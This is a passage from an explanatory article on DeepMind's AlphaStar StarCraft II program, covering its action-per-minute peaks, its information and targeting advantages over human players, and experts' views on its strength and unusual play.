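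Korzekwa's evidence is more useful on this point. In the suspected AlphaStar replays he examined, the highest peak was 380 APM, outside combat. If AlphaStar did play those games, DeepMind had removed most of the extreme bursts critics complained about in January. The paper's peaks are higher than his, perhaps because they were measured over shorter periods.

AlphaStar kept some other advantages. It received lists of units instead of an image, and these included information that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades or how soon it could fire again. It could also perform precise and completely different actions from one step to the next. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar could select units more flexibly than a person and target places outside its camera view more accurately, although its targeting within the view was less accurate. They say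 it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, because its training had kept it close to human play. They support this with TLO's statement, but a count of how often AlphaStar used these abilities would have been more convincing.

Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date but thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and not close to world-champion level. The ladder games could not settle this, because anonymity prevented most opponents from studying AlphaStar and preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues say they did not directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play.

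Even under fair limits, AlphaStar did not play like a human. It had learned from 971,000 recorded human games, and its later training penalised it for departing from what it had learned, but the main goal was to win. Kelazhur, who praised its speed as comparable to a professional's, called its gameplay "unimaginably unusual".
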